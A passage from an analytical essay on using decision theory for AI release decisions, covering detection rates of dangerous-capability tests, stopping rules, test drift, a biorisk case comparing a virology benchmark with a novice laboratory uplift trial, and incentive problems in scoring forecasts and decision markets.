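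If the tests detect abilities at a constant rate k for each unit of danger, a model that is d units over a threshold goes undetected with probability e^(−kd). In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is 5 and the most dangerous possible model is at 10. With a detection rate of 0.5, that model has an 8% chance of going undetected. If the testers never build good tests for dangers above 6, and the rate there falls to 0.1, the chance rises to about 40%. If the threshold is also in the poorly tested range, the chance can exceed 80%.

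Because this model of testing has no false alarms, the chance that an AI model over the threshold escapes detection is also the likelihood ratio of a clean result. With a K of 100 and even odds, that chance must be at most 0.01, so kd must be at least 4.6. Even with a detection rate of 2, four times as high as before, a clean result is strong enough evidence only against the AI model being at least 2.3 units over the threshold. An AI model just over the threshold would usually pass. Companies that write a threshold into their policies therefore need their best tests for capabilities just above it.

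Bova and colleagues add that spending the whole budget there would also be a mistake, because nobody would then see models approaching the threshold. They recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests for more severe dangers. They could not apply their model to real evaluations, such as METR's tests of research skills, because detection rates are hard to infer from published scores. Their model is better for finding gaps in a set of tests than for calculating a particular risk.

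### Whether the evidence can determine the decision

More testing of the same type won't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of virology questions correctly, but only one can guide a beginner through the laboratory work. A company that would restrict that model and release the other can't tell which is which from their scores, no matter how precisely it measures them.

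*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) describes a way to check whether a benchmark provides enough information for a decision. Evaluators group all the candidates with the same test results, then check whether the same action would be right for every candidate in a group. If it would be for every group, the benchmark is complete for that decision. If candidates in the same group need different actions, no average, ranking or confidence score calculated from those results can tell them apart, so evaluators have to measure something new.

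Their main examples come from chemistry and materials science. In Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests, they used seven laboratory tests to predict the result of another. Of the groups with identical results on the seven, 97.9% were mixed. In JARVIS, a materials database, they used predictions of one property to decide whether another property was above a cutoff. They compared always acting on the benchmark with a more cautious policy, which acts only when the benchmark clearly settles the matter and otherwise pays for the missing measurement:

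| | Wrong decisions from the benchmark alone | Wrong decisions under the cautious policy | Cases settled without a new measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 | 1.19% | 0.027% | 0.66% |
| JARVIS | 20.3% | 0.128% | 2.46% |

Errors fell sharply, mostly because the cautious policy measured the property of interest directly in more than 97% of cases (last column). In JARVIS, the policy saved money if a new measurement cost less than 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision. In Tox21, where the benchmark alone was seldom wrong, the limit was 1.18%.

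None of these decisions was about releasing an AI model. The closest example used eight image classifiers, and their results on clean images were not enough to settle about 23% of the claims about their performance on corrupted images. For dangerous capabilities, the missing measurement might be a human uplift trial, which is much more expensive than another benchmark.

Completeness is also stricter than the cost-loss rule requires. If 1 model in 1,000 with a certain score is dangerous, the group is mixed, but a company with a threshold of 1% should still release all of them. The check is most useful before anyone buys a test. If decision-makers can describe two reasonably likely models that would get the same result but need opposite treatment, they should consider buying a different test.

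### Stopping when the next result is worth less than it costs

Testing costs money and delays models that turn out to be safe. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) sets out the economics of a different task, searching a collection for relevant documents. The searcher should certainly stop once even perfect information would be worth less than the cost of reading the next document. Before that point, the searcher should compare that cost with the expected gain from the next document. Both must be in the same unit, such as pounds, so that £5 of an analyst's time can be compared with £200 of avoided litigation.

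In an invented example, delaying an acceptable AI model costs a company $1 million, and releasing a dangerous one costs it $100 million. The company's model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. A red-team campaign costs $150,000 and finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Without testing, the company should delay, which has a 50% chance of losing $1 million needlessly. Perfect information would therefore be worth $500,000.

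The first campaign is worth nothing by itself, because a clean result would leave a risk of 10% and the company would still delay. After two clean results, the risk would be 1.2%, still slightly too high. Only a third clean result would lower it enough, to 0.14%. If the company bought a campaign only when that campaign alone was worth its price, it would never buy the first.

The company should instead value the whole plan, which is to run up to three campaigns and release the model only if all three are clean. There is a 36.45% chance that the model is safe and passes, which saves $1 million, and a 0.05% chance that it is dangerous and passes, which costs $100 million. Before testing costs, the plan is worth $364,500 − $50,000 = $314,500. Since the company can stop at the first finding, it expects to run 1.91 campaigns at a cost of $286,500, which leaves a net gain of only $28,000.

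After three clean campaigns, the remaining risk of 0.14% has an expected cost of $137,000. Perfect information couldn't save more than that, and a fourth campaign costs $150,000, so the company should stop testing and release the model.

### Stopping rules for AI tests

Published stopping rules for AI tests mostly leave out the consequences of errors. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops a test when its estimate of the model's success rate is precise enough. After each batch of results, the tool calculates a range that contains the true success rate with 97% probability, given the data and some starting assumptions. In nine trials, stopping once this range was less than 5 percentage points wide would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs and changed the final scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 100.

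Tests of dangerous capabilities can stop too early, because the range around the measured success rate narrows quickly when a model almost always fails. In one simulation, the true success rate was 0.65%, but the basic rule stopped after 120 attempts with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. In another run, it could have stopped before the model succeeded once. The tool therefore requires a range five times narrower when the measured rate is very low. With this safeguard, the simulation ran for 910 attempts and gave an estimate of 0.8%.

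Precision alone is still a poor guide to whether a result is good enough for a decision. If a regulator needs to know whether the rate is above 1%, a range from 0% to 4% doesn't settle the question, even though it is narrow enough for the basic rule. The regulator could act on a range from 40% to 60%, which is too wide for the rule, because all of it is well above 1%.

One rule in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a release decision. It stops testing as soon as the score is confidently above or below a chosen threshold. Another rule stops testing when a meaningful result has become unlikely. The method also corrects for peeking by making each check stricter. Someone who checks an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every batch, and stops at the first favourable one, has many chances to be fooled by luck, so the true error rate is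 higher than 5%. On a leaderboard of 206 models that handle images and text, stopping at a margin of 2.5 points either way cut the cost by 80%.

All these methods estimate how often a known type of success or failure occurs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead gives an upper limit on the chance that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This is like estimating the chance that the next animal seen in a forest will belong to a new species. If new species keep turning up, many more probably remain. The paper's upper limit holds with 95% confidence however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing once it is low enough.

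The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures were sorted into 538 types. Bringing the limit below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions drawn at random from this set. Using an AI judge for most of the labelling reduced the sessions that needed a fully reliable label to 896, but raised the total to 8,943.

A 10% chance of a new type of failure is far above the thresholds for serious harm. The method also treats every failure alike, whether an agent misnames a file or deletes a company's records. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can limit the expected cost of unseen failures if a sufficiently rare one could do unlimited damage. A developer who can cap the damage can limit that cost. If no session can cost more than $100 and the chance of a new type of failure is at most 10%, such failures add at most $10 to the expected cost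 of the next session.

The Bayesian calculation in the red-team example uses the costs directly, but it also requires prior odds and the test's error rates. The limit on unseen failures needs neither, so it is harder for a company to bias in its own favour. The limit is a reasonable choice for finding ordinary bugs before a launch. For a rare catastrophe, the company has to reason from prior odds and costs, and it should publish its assumptions so that others can substitute their own.

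### How long the evidence lasts

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied how quickly test results go out of date, using an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026.

Zhang and Esposito first had to make the two reviewers' scores comparable. The reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer. The agent was improving over the same months, and the stricter scores hid nearly all of the improvement. After correcting for the difference between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found a gain of 0.53 standard deviations. They could separate the agent's improvement from the change in reviewers only because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches. Upgrading an AI judge halfway through a series of tests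 would cause the same problem.

They then estimated how much the agent's reliability changed for reasons that the company's records didn't explain. Without new tests, uncertainty about the agent grew with the square root of time. After about five weeks, it reached 0.20 standard deviations, as large as the biggest change they had measured around any of the company's updates. From then on, the company could not have told whether a change of that size had happened.

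The five-week figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from one week to 21. Most of the unexplained movement came in a single step in late May, not as a steady drift, and the records show no update to the live system at that time. Someone may have changed a setting without recording it, the supplier may have altered the underlying model without changing its name, or the mix of job applicants may have changed. A company that kept better records and used a fixed version of its model could probably rely on its tests for longer.

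The best interval between tests also depends on costs. When each batch of tests is large enough to be accurate, Zhang and Esposito's formula for the number of weeks is:

h = √(2c/(κq))

Here c is the cost of a batch, q is the variance that the unexplained changes add each week, and κ is the weekly cost of each unit of variance in the company's estimate. They estimated a weekly movement of 0.086 standard deviations, which makes q 0.0074, but they didn't know c or κ. If a batch cost $10,000 and κ were $100,000, the company should test about every five weeks. If a batch cost four times as much, the company should wait twice as long between tests.

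The formula assumes that the company can fix what it finds. If it can't, or if its repair schedule is already settled, testing has no value, however often the company does it. The company in this example got new scores about every two weeks but updated the live agent only three times in five months. Faster repairs might have helped more than extra tests.

The same reasoning applies to evidence about dangerous capabilities, although an interview agent's reliability is a poor guide to how quickly that evidence expires. The company in the red-team example released its model at a risk of 0.14%. Suppose that each week brings a 0.1% chance of an unnoticed change that makes the model dangerous, such as a new tool that lets it carry out attacks. The risk would pass the 1% threshold in the ninth week. If withdrawing the model costs as much as delaying it would have, the original tests would then no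 longer justify keeping it on the market. The company should plan to retest before then, and immediately after any known change.

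## A worked case: biological risk, a laboratory trial and safeguards

For biological risk, researchers have published most of what a release decision needs: test results, forecasts of how the danger would change given those results, and estimates of how well safeguards would work. They have not published the costs of the safeguards. The two best-known tests also gave opposing results.

### A benchmark that fell years early

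In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. Participants then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI models gained various abilities by early 2026.

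One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most participants did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

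In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% with two safeguards: AI companies kept their models' weights private and made their filters hard to get round, and the law required sellers of made-to-order genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or 89%, but an AI company controls only the first.

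Taken at face value, o3's score meant that AI had added 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. Safeguards that removed the whole increase would be worth buying if they cost less per year than 1.2% of L, the loss from an epidemic.

### A trial that surprised the forecasters

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

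The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks that together model the making of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

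Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The last column below is the difference between the medians:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 |
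| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The superforecasters predicted both success rates much more accurately than the virologists did, but the two groups expected nearly the same uplift. The uplift matters more for a decision about AI safeguards, because a filter on an AI model doesn't stop people who could succeed with the internet alone.

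The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also gave estimates for hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate would be 0.7% if 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

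### From the result to a decision

The forecasters did not estimate what safeguards cost or what the trial was worth, but their medians are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose safeguards remove all of the risk added by AI and no other risk. If the trial finds a fivefold uplift, safeguards would lower the yearly risk from 0.7% to 0.3%, which is worth 0.4% of L. If it finds no uplift, they are worth about nothing because there is no added risk to remove.

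Assigning a dollar value to L lets us express these results in money. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would be about $800 billion, close to the $1 trillion in the second survey. If L is $1 trillion, the safeguards are worth up to $4 billion a year after a fivefold uplift.

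The table shows the value of information from such a trial. It assumes, for illustration, a 10% chance that the trial finds a fivefold uplift and a 90% chance that it finds none, and that the finding is correct:

| Yearly cost of safeguards | Cost-loss ratio | Best choice without the trial | After a fivefold uplift | After no uplift | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.02% | Act | Act | Do not act | $180 million |
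| $1 billion | 0.1% | Do not act | Act | Do not act | $300 million |
| $3 billion | 0.3% | Do not act | Act | Do not act | $100 million |
| $5 billion | 0.5% | Do not act | Do not act | Do not act | 0 |

In the second row, for example, the trial has a 10% chance of prompting someone to spend $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $4 billion. The trial could change the choice only for someone with a cost-loss ratio below about 0.4%, or 0.36% if the safeguards removed 89% of the increase, as in the first survey's scenario. Only a more extreme result would matter to people with higher ratios. For example, if half of the participants succeeded, the increase would be one percentage point.

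The real trial cost $1.9 million, according to an essay by one of the people who ran it (METR, 2026). For a government considering a $1 billion safeguard, the trial would have been worth that price even if the chance of finding a fivefold uplift had been only 1 in 1,500.

These ratios use the whole public loss. A developer that expected to pay only $10 billion of the $1 trillion would have a ratio of 10% for the same $1 billion safeguard. None of the results the forecasters considered would make the safeguard worth its cost to that developer.

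Righetti's own model, which covers attacks by individuals or very small groups, gives a much larger loss. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and an L of about $12 trillion. A 0.4-percentage-point increase in risk would then justify spending up to $47 billion a year on safeguards, instead of $4 billion. The estimate is very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the median estimate from 11 reviewers was 0.6%.

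### How much the medians can support

The 0.4% limit is based on medians, but individual forecasts varied widely. In the second survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the original risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. A government that relied on one forecaster instead of the median could reach very different conclusions depending on which one it chose. The samples also differed between the two surveys and between the two rounds of the second. The second survey counted economic damage as well as deaths, so the two 0.3% baselines do not refer to exactly the same event.

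A larger problem is that the calculation treats conditional forecasts as causal effects. If someone who expects AI to pass a virology test in the 2030s has to assume that it passed by early 2026, they will imagine a world where AI is advancing much faster than they thought. Their risk estimate for 2028 then includes the risk from everything else AI might be able to do by then. A filter on virology questions would not remove all of that risk.

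The second survey gives some reason to think this happened. It took place after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the top team of virologists. If that achievement alone had raised the risk to 1.5%, the new forecasters should have started near that figure, but their median was 0.3%. They were different people, and some may not have known about o3's score or have doubted that it mattered. Still, a government that had bought safeguards because of the 1.5% estimate would have found little support for that estimate in the second survey.

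The safeguards may also have benefits that the calculation leaves out. Screening orders for genetic material would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. If screening prevented a third of a 0.2% risk, it would be worth 0.07% of L, or about $700 million a year, regardless of a trial's results about AI.

The trial also did not show that AI gives no help. Nine participants completed the core tasks, four of them with AI. If AI makes no difference, each success is about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four of the nine come from the AI group is 24%. That chance falls to 10% if AI doubles the success rate, and to under 1% if AI multiplies it by five. The result therefore favours no effect over a fivefold increase by a factor of more than 30, but favours no effect over a doubling by a factor of only about 2.5. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had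 only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for far more people to succeed in both groups.

Even a possible doubling of the success rate is enough to justify a cheap safeguard. Suppose that before the trial, a government saw a 30% chance that AI doubles the rate from 5% to 10%, and a 70% chance that it has no effect. The trial would lower the 30% to about 15%. If the added risk is proportional to the added successes, a doubling adds a quarter as much risk as a fivefold uplift, or 0.1 percentage points. The expected increase in risk is then 0.015 points, so a safeguard that removed it would still be worth $150 million a year.

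### Why the benchmark and the trial disagreed

The Virology Capabilities Test measures what a model knows, while the trial measured what beginners can do with a model's help. On the test, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. But experts wrote those questions in technical language. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

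Lack of effort with the models explains little of the result, because on the one task where enough people succeeded for a comparison, participants who used AI more did no better than those who used it less. Many participants may have needed more skill with the models than they could gain from four hours of training. A real attacker could practise for longer or use tools that others had built on a model. But an attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials, which Active Site supplied. The trial may therefore overstate or understate the help that AI would give in practice.

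The two tests are useful at different stages. When models scored well below experts, a benchmark was an easy way to rule out serious help, because a model that could guide a beginner through laboratory work would probably not have failed the questions. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger. METR's essay likewise argues that benchmarks are no longer enough to assess the risk, now that models beat experts on most biology benchmarks.

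For a government deciding on safeguards in 2025, the trial was the better guide to what beginners could do with the models then available. The benchmark gave an earlier warning, and evaluators can rerun it on every new model. METR estimates that creating the benchmark cost about $0.4 million, roughly a fifth of the trial's cost, but it considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle to trials than money. A team of four spent more than a year on this trial, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

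### Evidence from 2026

Studies of computer-based work have found much larger effects than the trial did. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), contrasts the trial with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet across eight sets of biology tasks. The study concludes that AI can bring people with little training up to expert level or beyond. Its tasks required no hands-on work, so the 4.16 figure cannot be used as a measure of the fivefold laboratory uplift in the forecasting survey. A government that used it that way would overstate the case for safeguards.

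The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get only by doing laboratory work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that tacit knowledge is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The low success rates in both groups count against their argument, although eight weeks is a short time to learn.

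A reanalysis of the trial suggests that bad advice from the models also held participants back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer. They found that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting a key planning step right, which put the success rate at 21% and made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

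They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a finding of little uplift in mid-2025 is weaker evidence about today's models than about o3. The 41% is an upper estimate of how well participants did the practical part, since some of those with faulty plans might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

Newer models still make planning mistakes. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design a complete piece of laboratory work of the kind used in that task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. It passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol, and 14 of those 50 tasks remained unsolved after ten attempts each. Most failures were near misses that an experienced biologist would catch but a beginner might not. A beginner would also struggle to pick out the one good plan among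 ten.

Harder benchmarks like this one restore some of the value that older ones have lost. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about models, but a set of difficult ones still does. Recent gains are concentrated in those difficult tasks, which researchers think are the most relevant to real risks. These gains are a reason to expect more uplift than in 2025, but they don't show how much more.

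Another laboratory trial could measure how much AI helps. After learning the first result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected the success rate with AI to be only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These numbers may be well off, because the forecasters had just overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, and participants in the earlier survey had underestimated how soon AI would pass the virology test. But a repeat would be worth paying for even if a large uplift is unlikely. If there were a 1% chance of finding a fivefold uplift, the trial would be worth $30 million, about 16 times what the first one cost, to a government considering the $1 billion safeguard.

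METR's essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to cover the models released in between. This works only if a company can tighten safeguards after a release. A company that keeps its weights private can do so, provided it has built the safeguards by the time the result arrives. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it would need the result before the release, and the months of waiting would be a drawback of the trial.

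## Scoring forecasts whose outcomes are prevented or never observed

If a government heeds a warning of an engineered epidemic and buys safeguards that work, the epidemic never happens, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Other forecasts go unscored because the event is too rare or too far off, or because, as with human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

Meteorologists mostly avoid this problem because a tornado warning does not stop the tornado. Even if people take shelter, an evaluator can still check whether the tornado came. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call weather a "level-one" system, in which predictions don't affect outcomes, as opposed to a "level-two" system, in which they do. For example, a forecast of higher oil prices can lead people to buy oil, which raises the price. AI releases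 are a level-two system whenever companies act on the forecasts.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

Suppose the developer with a 6.7% threshold for a safeguard that prevents 60% of the loss, here by stopping 60% of attacks, plans 100 releases. Each has a 10% chance of leading to an attack without the safeguard and a 4% chance with it. If a forecaster announces 10%, the developer adds the safeguard, and about four attacks follow. If the forecast is 4%, the developer leaves it out, and about ten follow. Neither forecast matches the attack rate that follows, but the 10% forecast leads to about six fewer attacks.

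Hospitals have the same difficulty. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond to a high predicted risk by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A model can therefore look less accurate because it prompts better treatment.

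*The early warning paradox* (Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a related effect with data from King's College Hospital in London. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of bleeding, which doctors can treat. In the hospital's records, haemoglobin predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance, while age, which doctors cannot change, was a far stronger predictor. A hospital that chose its warning signs by accuracy alone might send doctors to its oldest patients instead of those who are bleeding.

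A fall in accuracy can even be a good sign, depending on what people did before they had the forecasts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a simple case with two groups of patients. If doctors used to treat nobody and now treat patients with high predicted risk, a fall in the model's ability to rank patients by risk means the treatment helped. If doctors used to treat everyone and now treat all but those with low predicted risk, the same fall means the change did harm. In this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for decisions, because the patients' outcomes have not changed.

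Forecasts can also make themselves come true. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives certain patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital refuses them a machine that oxygenates the blood because their chance is below 10%. They die, and the next version of the model gives similar patients a 0% chance. A forecast that a safety technique will fail could come true in the same way if it led companies to stop funding the technique.

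Forecasters shouldn't get credit for a false alarm just because someone may have heeded it. Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which alerts for kidney injury changed what doctors did, but neither trial found a benefit to patients. At non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the group without alerts.

### Forecasting each option separately

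The developer's forecaster can avoid the contradiction by giving a conditional forecast for each option, 10% without the safeguard and 4% with it. Both forecasts can be right, and the developer needs the difference between them to decide. The safeguard costs 4% of the loss and lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, so it is worth adding.

But each release happens either with the safeguard or without it. After 100 releases with the safeguard, an evaluator can check the 4% forecast but not the 10% forecast for releases without it. A forecaster who said 50% without the safeguard and 4% with it would get the same score, while making the safeguard look nearly eight times as valuable. Conditional trees have the same problem, since only one answer to each question comes true.

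Comparing releases with and without the safeguard won't reveal the missing outcome if companies add safeguards to the models they think most dangerous. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of COVID-19 mask mandates. A forecaster may expect more deaths if a government requires masks, even while believing that masks save lives, because governments are most likely to require them when the outbreak is severe. The researchers therefore ask what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and nothing else changed. That wording makes the question clearer, but we still can't observe what would have happened under the option the government didn't choose.

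### How forecasters gain by steering the choice

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts in a decision market, which has a separate betting market for each option. The decision maker picks the option with the best forecast, and the organisers cancel the bets on the others. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm found in 2010 that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can still profit by causing a worse option to win.

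In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who is hiring one of two software developers, A and B. The markets give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn money only by correcting A's forecast, and only if the manager hires A. The expert can therefore profit by pretending that B is incompetent and pushing B's forecast below 70%. The manager then hires A, so nobody finds out whether B would have finished on time.

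A lone forecaster has a similar temptation. An honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where lower is better. That is 0.16 for a 20% risk of disaster and zero for a certain disaster, so an adviser who wants the best score would prefer the company to choose the certain disaster. Oesterheld and Conitzer demonstrate this problem with a similar example in *Decision Scoring Rules*.

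These forecasters care only about their scores, but many real ones also care about the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that such an expert has a clear incentive to misreport unless the scoring rule corrects for it. The correction may have to be large. If an employee believes a release has a 5% risk and reports 1%, their expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0016. At $10,000 a point, they expect to lose $16, which is unlikely to deter someone who gets a $50,000 bonus when the model goes on sale.

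### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues' remedy is for the decision maker to give every option some chance of being chosen, and for the organisers to divide each score by the probability given to the option that was chosen.

Suppose the market puts the risk of the developer's next release at 4% with the safeguard and 10% without it. An expert discovers that the risk without it is really 20%. After an honest report, the developer would add the safeguard, so the expert's discovery would earn nothing. If the expert claims instead that the safeguard barely works and leaves a risk of 19%, the developer will release the model without it. The table shows how much the expert can expect to improve on the market's Brier score:

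| | Honest report: 4% and 20% | Misleading report: 19% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| If the developer adds the safeguard | 0 | −0.0225 |
| If the developer leaves it out | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected reward if the developer follows the forecasts | 0 | 0.01 |
| Expected reward with random choice and weighting | 0.01 | −0.0125 |

In the last row, the developer follows the forecasts 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time. Improving the forecast for the unlikely option counts 20 times as much, which exactly offsets the 5% chance that the option is chosen. The expert can then expect the same reward as if the developer tested both options, and so does best by forecasting honestly. Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can make honesty the uniquely best strategy in a decision market unless every option has some chance of being chosen.

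This is hard to accept for a dangerous release. The developer would have to promise that, after reading an honest forecast of 20%, it would still release the model without the safeguard one time in 20. That would raise the average risk from 4% to 4.8%. If the safeguard costs the public $30 million and the loss $5 billion, as in the earlier example, keeping the promise would cost the public an expected $38.5 million per decision. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior" even for a manager who only risks hiring a slower programmer.

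If the random choice is rarer, the payments become too large. If the developer left out the safeguard one time in 1,000, the expected cost to the public would fall to $770,000, but score improvements on that option would be multiplied by 1,000. At $10,000 a point, the honest expert would receive $1.7 million if an attack followed and would owe $300,000 if it didn't. Few forecasters or organisers could afford such sums. Random choice makes more sense between two filters that look about equally safe.

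Other researchers have looked for ways to avoid random choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes using proxy forecasts. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, and the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option. A forecaster gains nothing by underrating a good option, because a rival's honest forecast still counts. If a forecaster overrates a bad option and it gets chosen, the rival wins by being more accurate. In equilibrium, the decision maker picks the best option without random choice. This works in theory if the forecasters know the same facts. If one of them is sincerely too optimistic, the decision maker will follow that forecast, which is dangerous for catastrophic risks.

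### Paying advisers by the outcome

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest giving the adviser a share of the result. An attack would cost the developer $500 million, and the developer's expected expense is $40 million with the safeguard and $100 million without it. An adviser who bears a ten-thousandth of this expects to lose $4,000 with the safeguard and $10,000 without it, and so wants the developer to use the safeguard, regardless of which outcome is easier to predict.

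The adviser's share purchases can also show how good they think the recommended option is. Suppose each share pays $1 if there is no attack, and the price rises as the adviser buys more. An adviser who thinks the risk of an attack is 4% will keep buying until the price reaches 96 cents.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scheme of this kind can reward honesty only about the best option and its expected value. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion and a 10% chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $100 million, so the scheme gives the adviser no reason to say which one the company faces. A regulator worried mainly about the larger loss would want to know. The scheme must also prevent advisers from profiting if the project fails, so it cannot let them bet against it.

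Employees who own company stock already have a stake in the company's outcome, which can differ from the public's. At a risk of 3%, for example, an adviser with company stock would recommend leaving out a safeguard that the public would want. Even a stake in the public's outcome would be a weak incentive for a catastrophe that might come decades after the adviser retires, and it would be useless for extinction.

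### Why payment for changed decisions rewards alarm

A company might want to reward evaluators whose reports change its decisions. Suppose it pays a testing firm $100,000 whenever a report leads it to add a safeguard, which it does if the reported risk is at least 2%. If the firm thinks the risk is 1%, it earns nothing by reporting that honestly and $100,000 by reporting 3%. If companies also paid for reports that led them to drop a safeguard, the firm would profit from reassuring those that already had one.

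A score for decision value works differently because it depends on the outcome as well as the report. If the safeguard would fully prevent the loss L, the honest report leaves the company with an expected loss of 0.01L, while the report of 3% makes it spend 0.02L. The honest report's expected score is therefore 0.01L better than the false alarm's, even though the honest report didn't change what the company did. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule, which gives any source of information the same value as the decision problem does.

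This score requires knowing whether the attack would have happened without the safeguard, which cannot be observed when the safeguard succeeds. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider paying experts according to how far their reports change the decision maker's beliefs, and show that in general this would undermine the incentive for honest advice. The only alternative they see is to pay for the value the information was expected to have before anyone saw it. For example, the team running a laboratory trial should get the same fee whether or not it finds an uplift.

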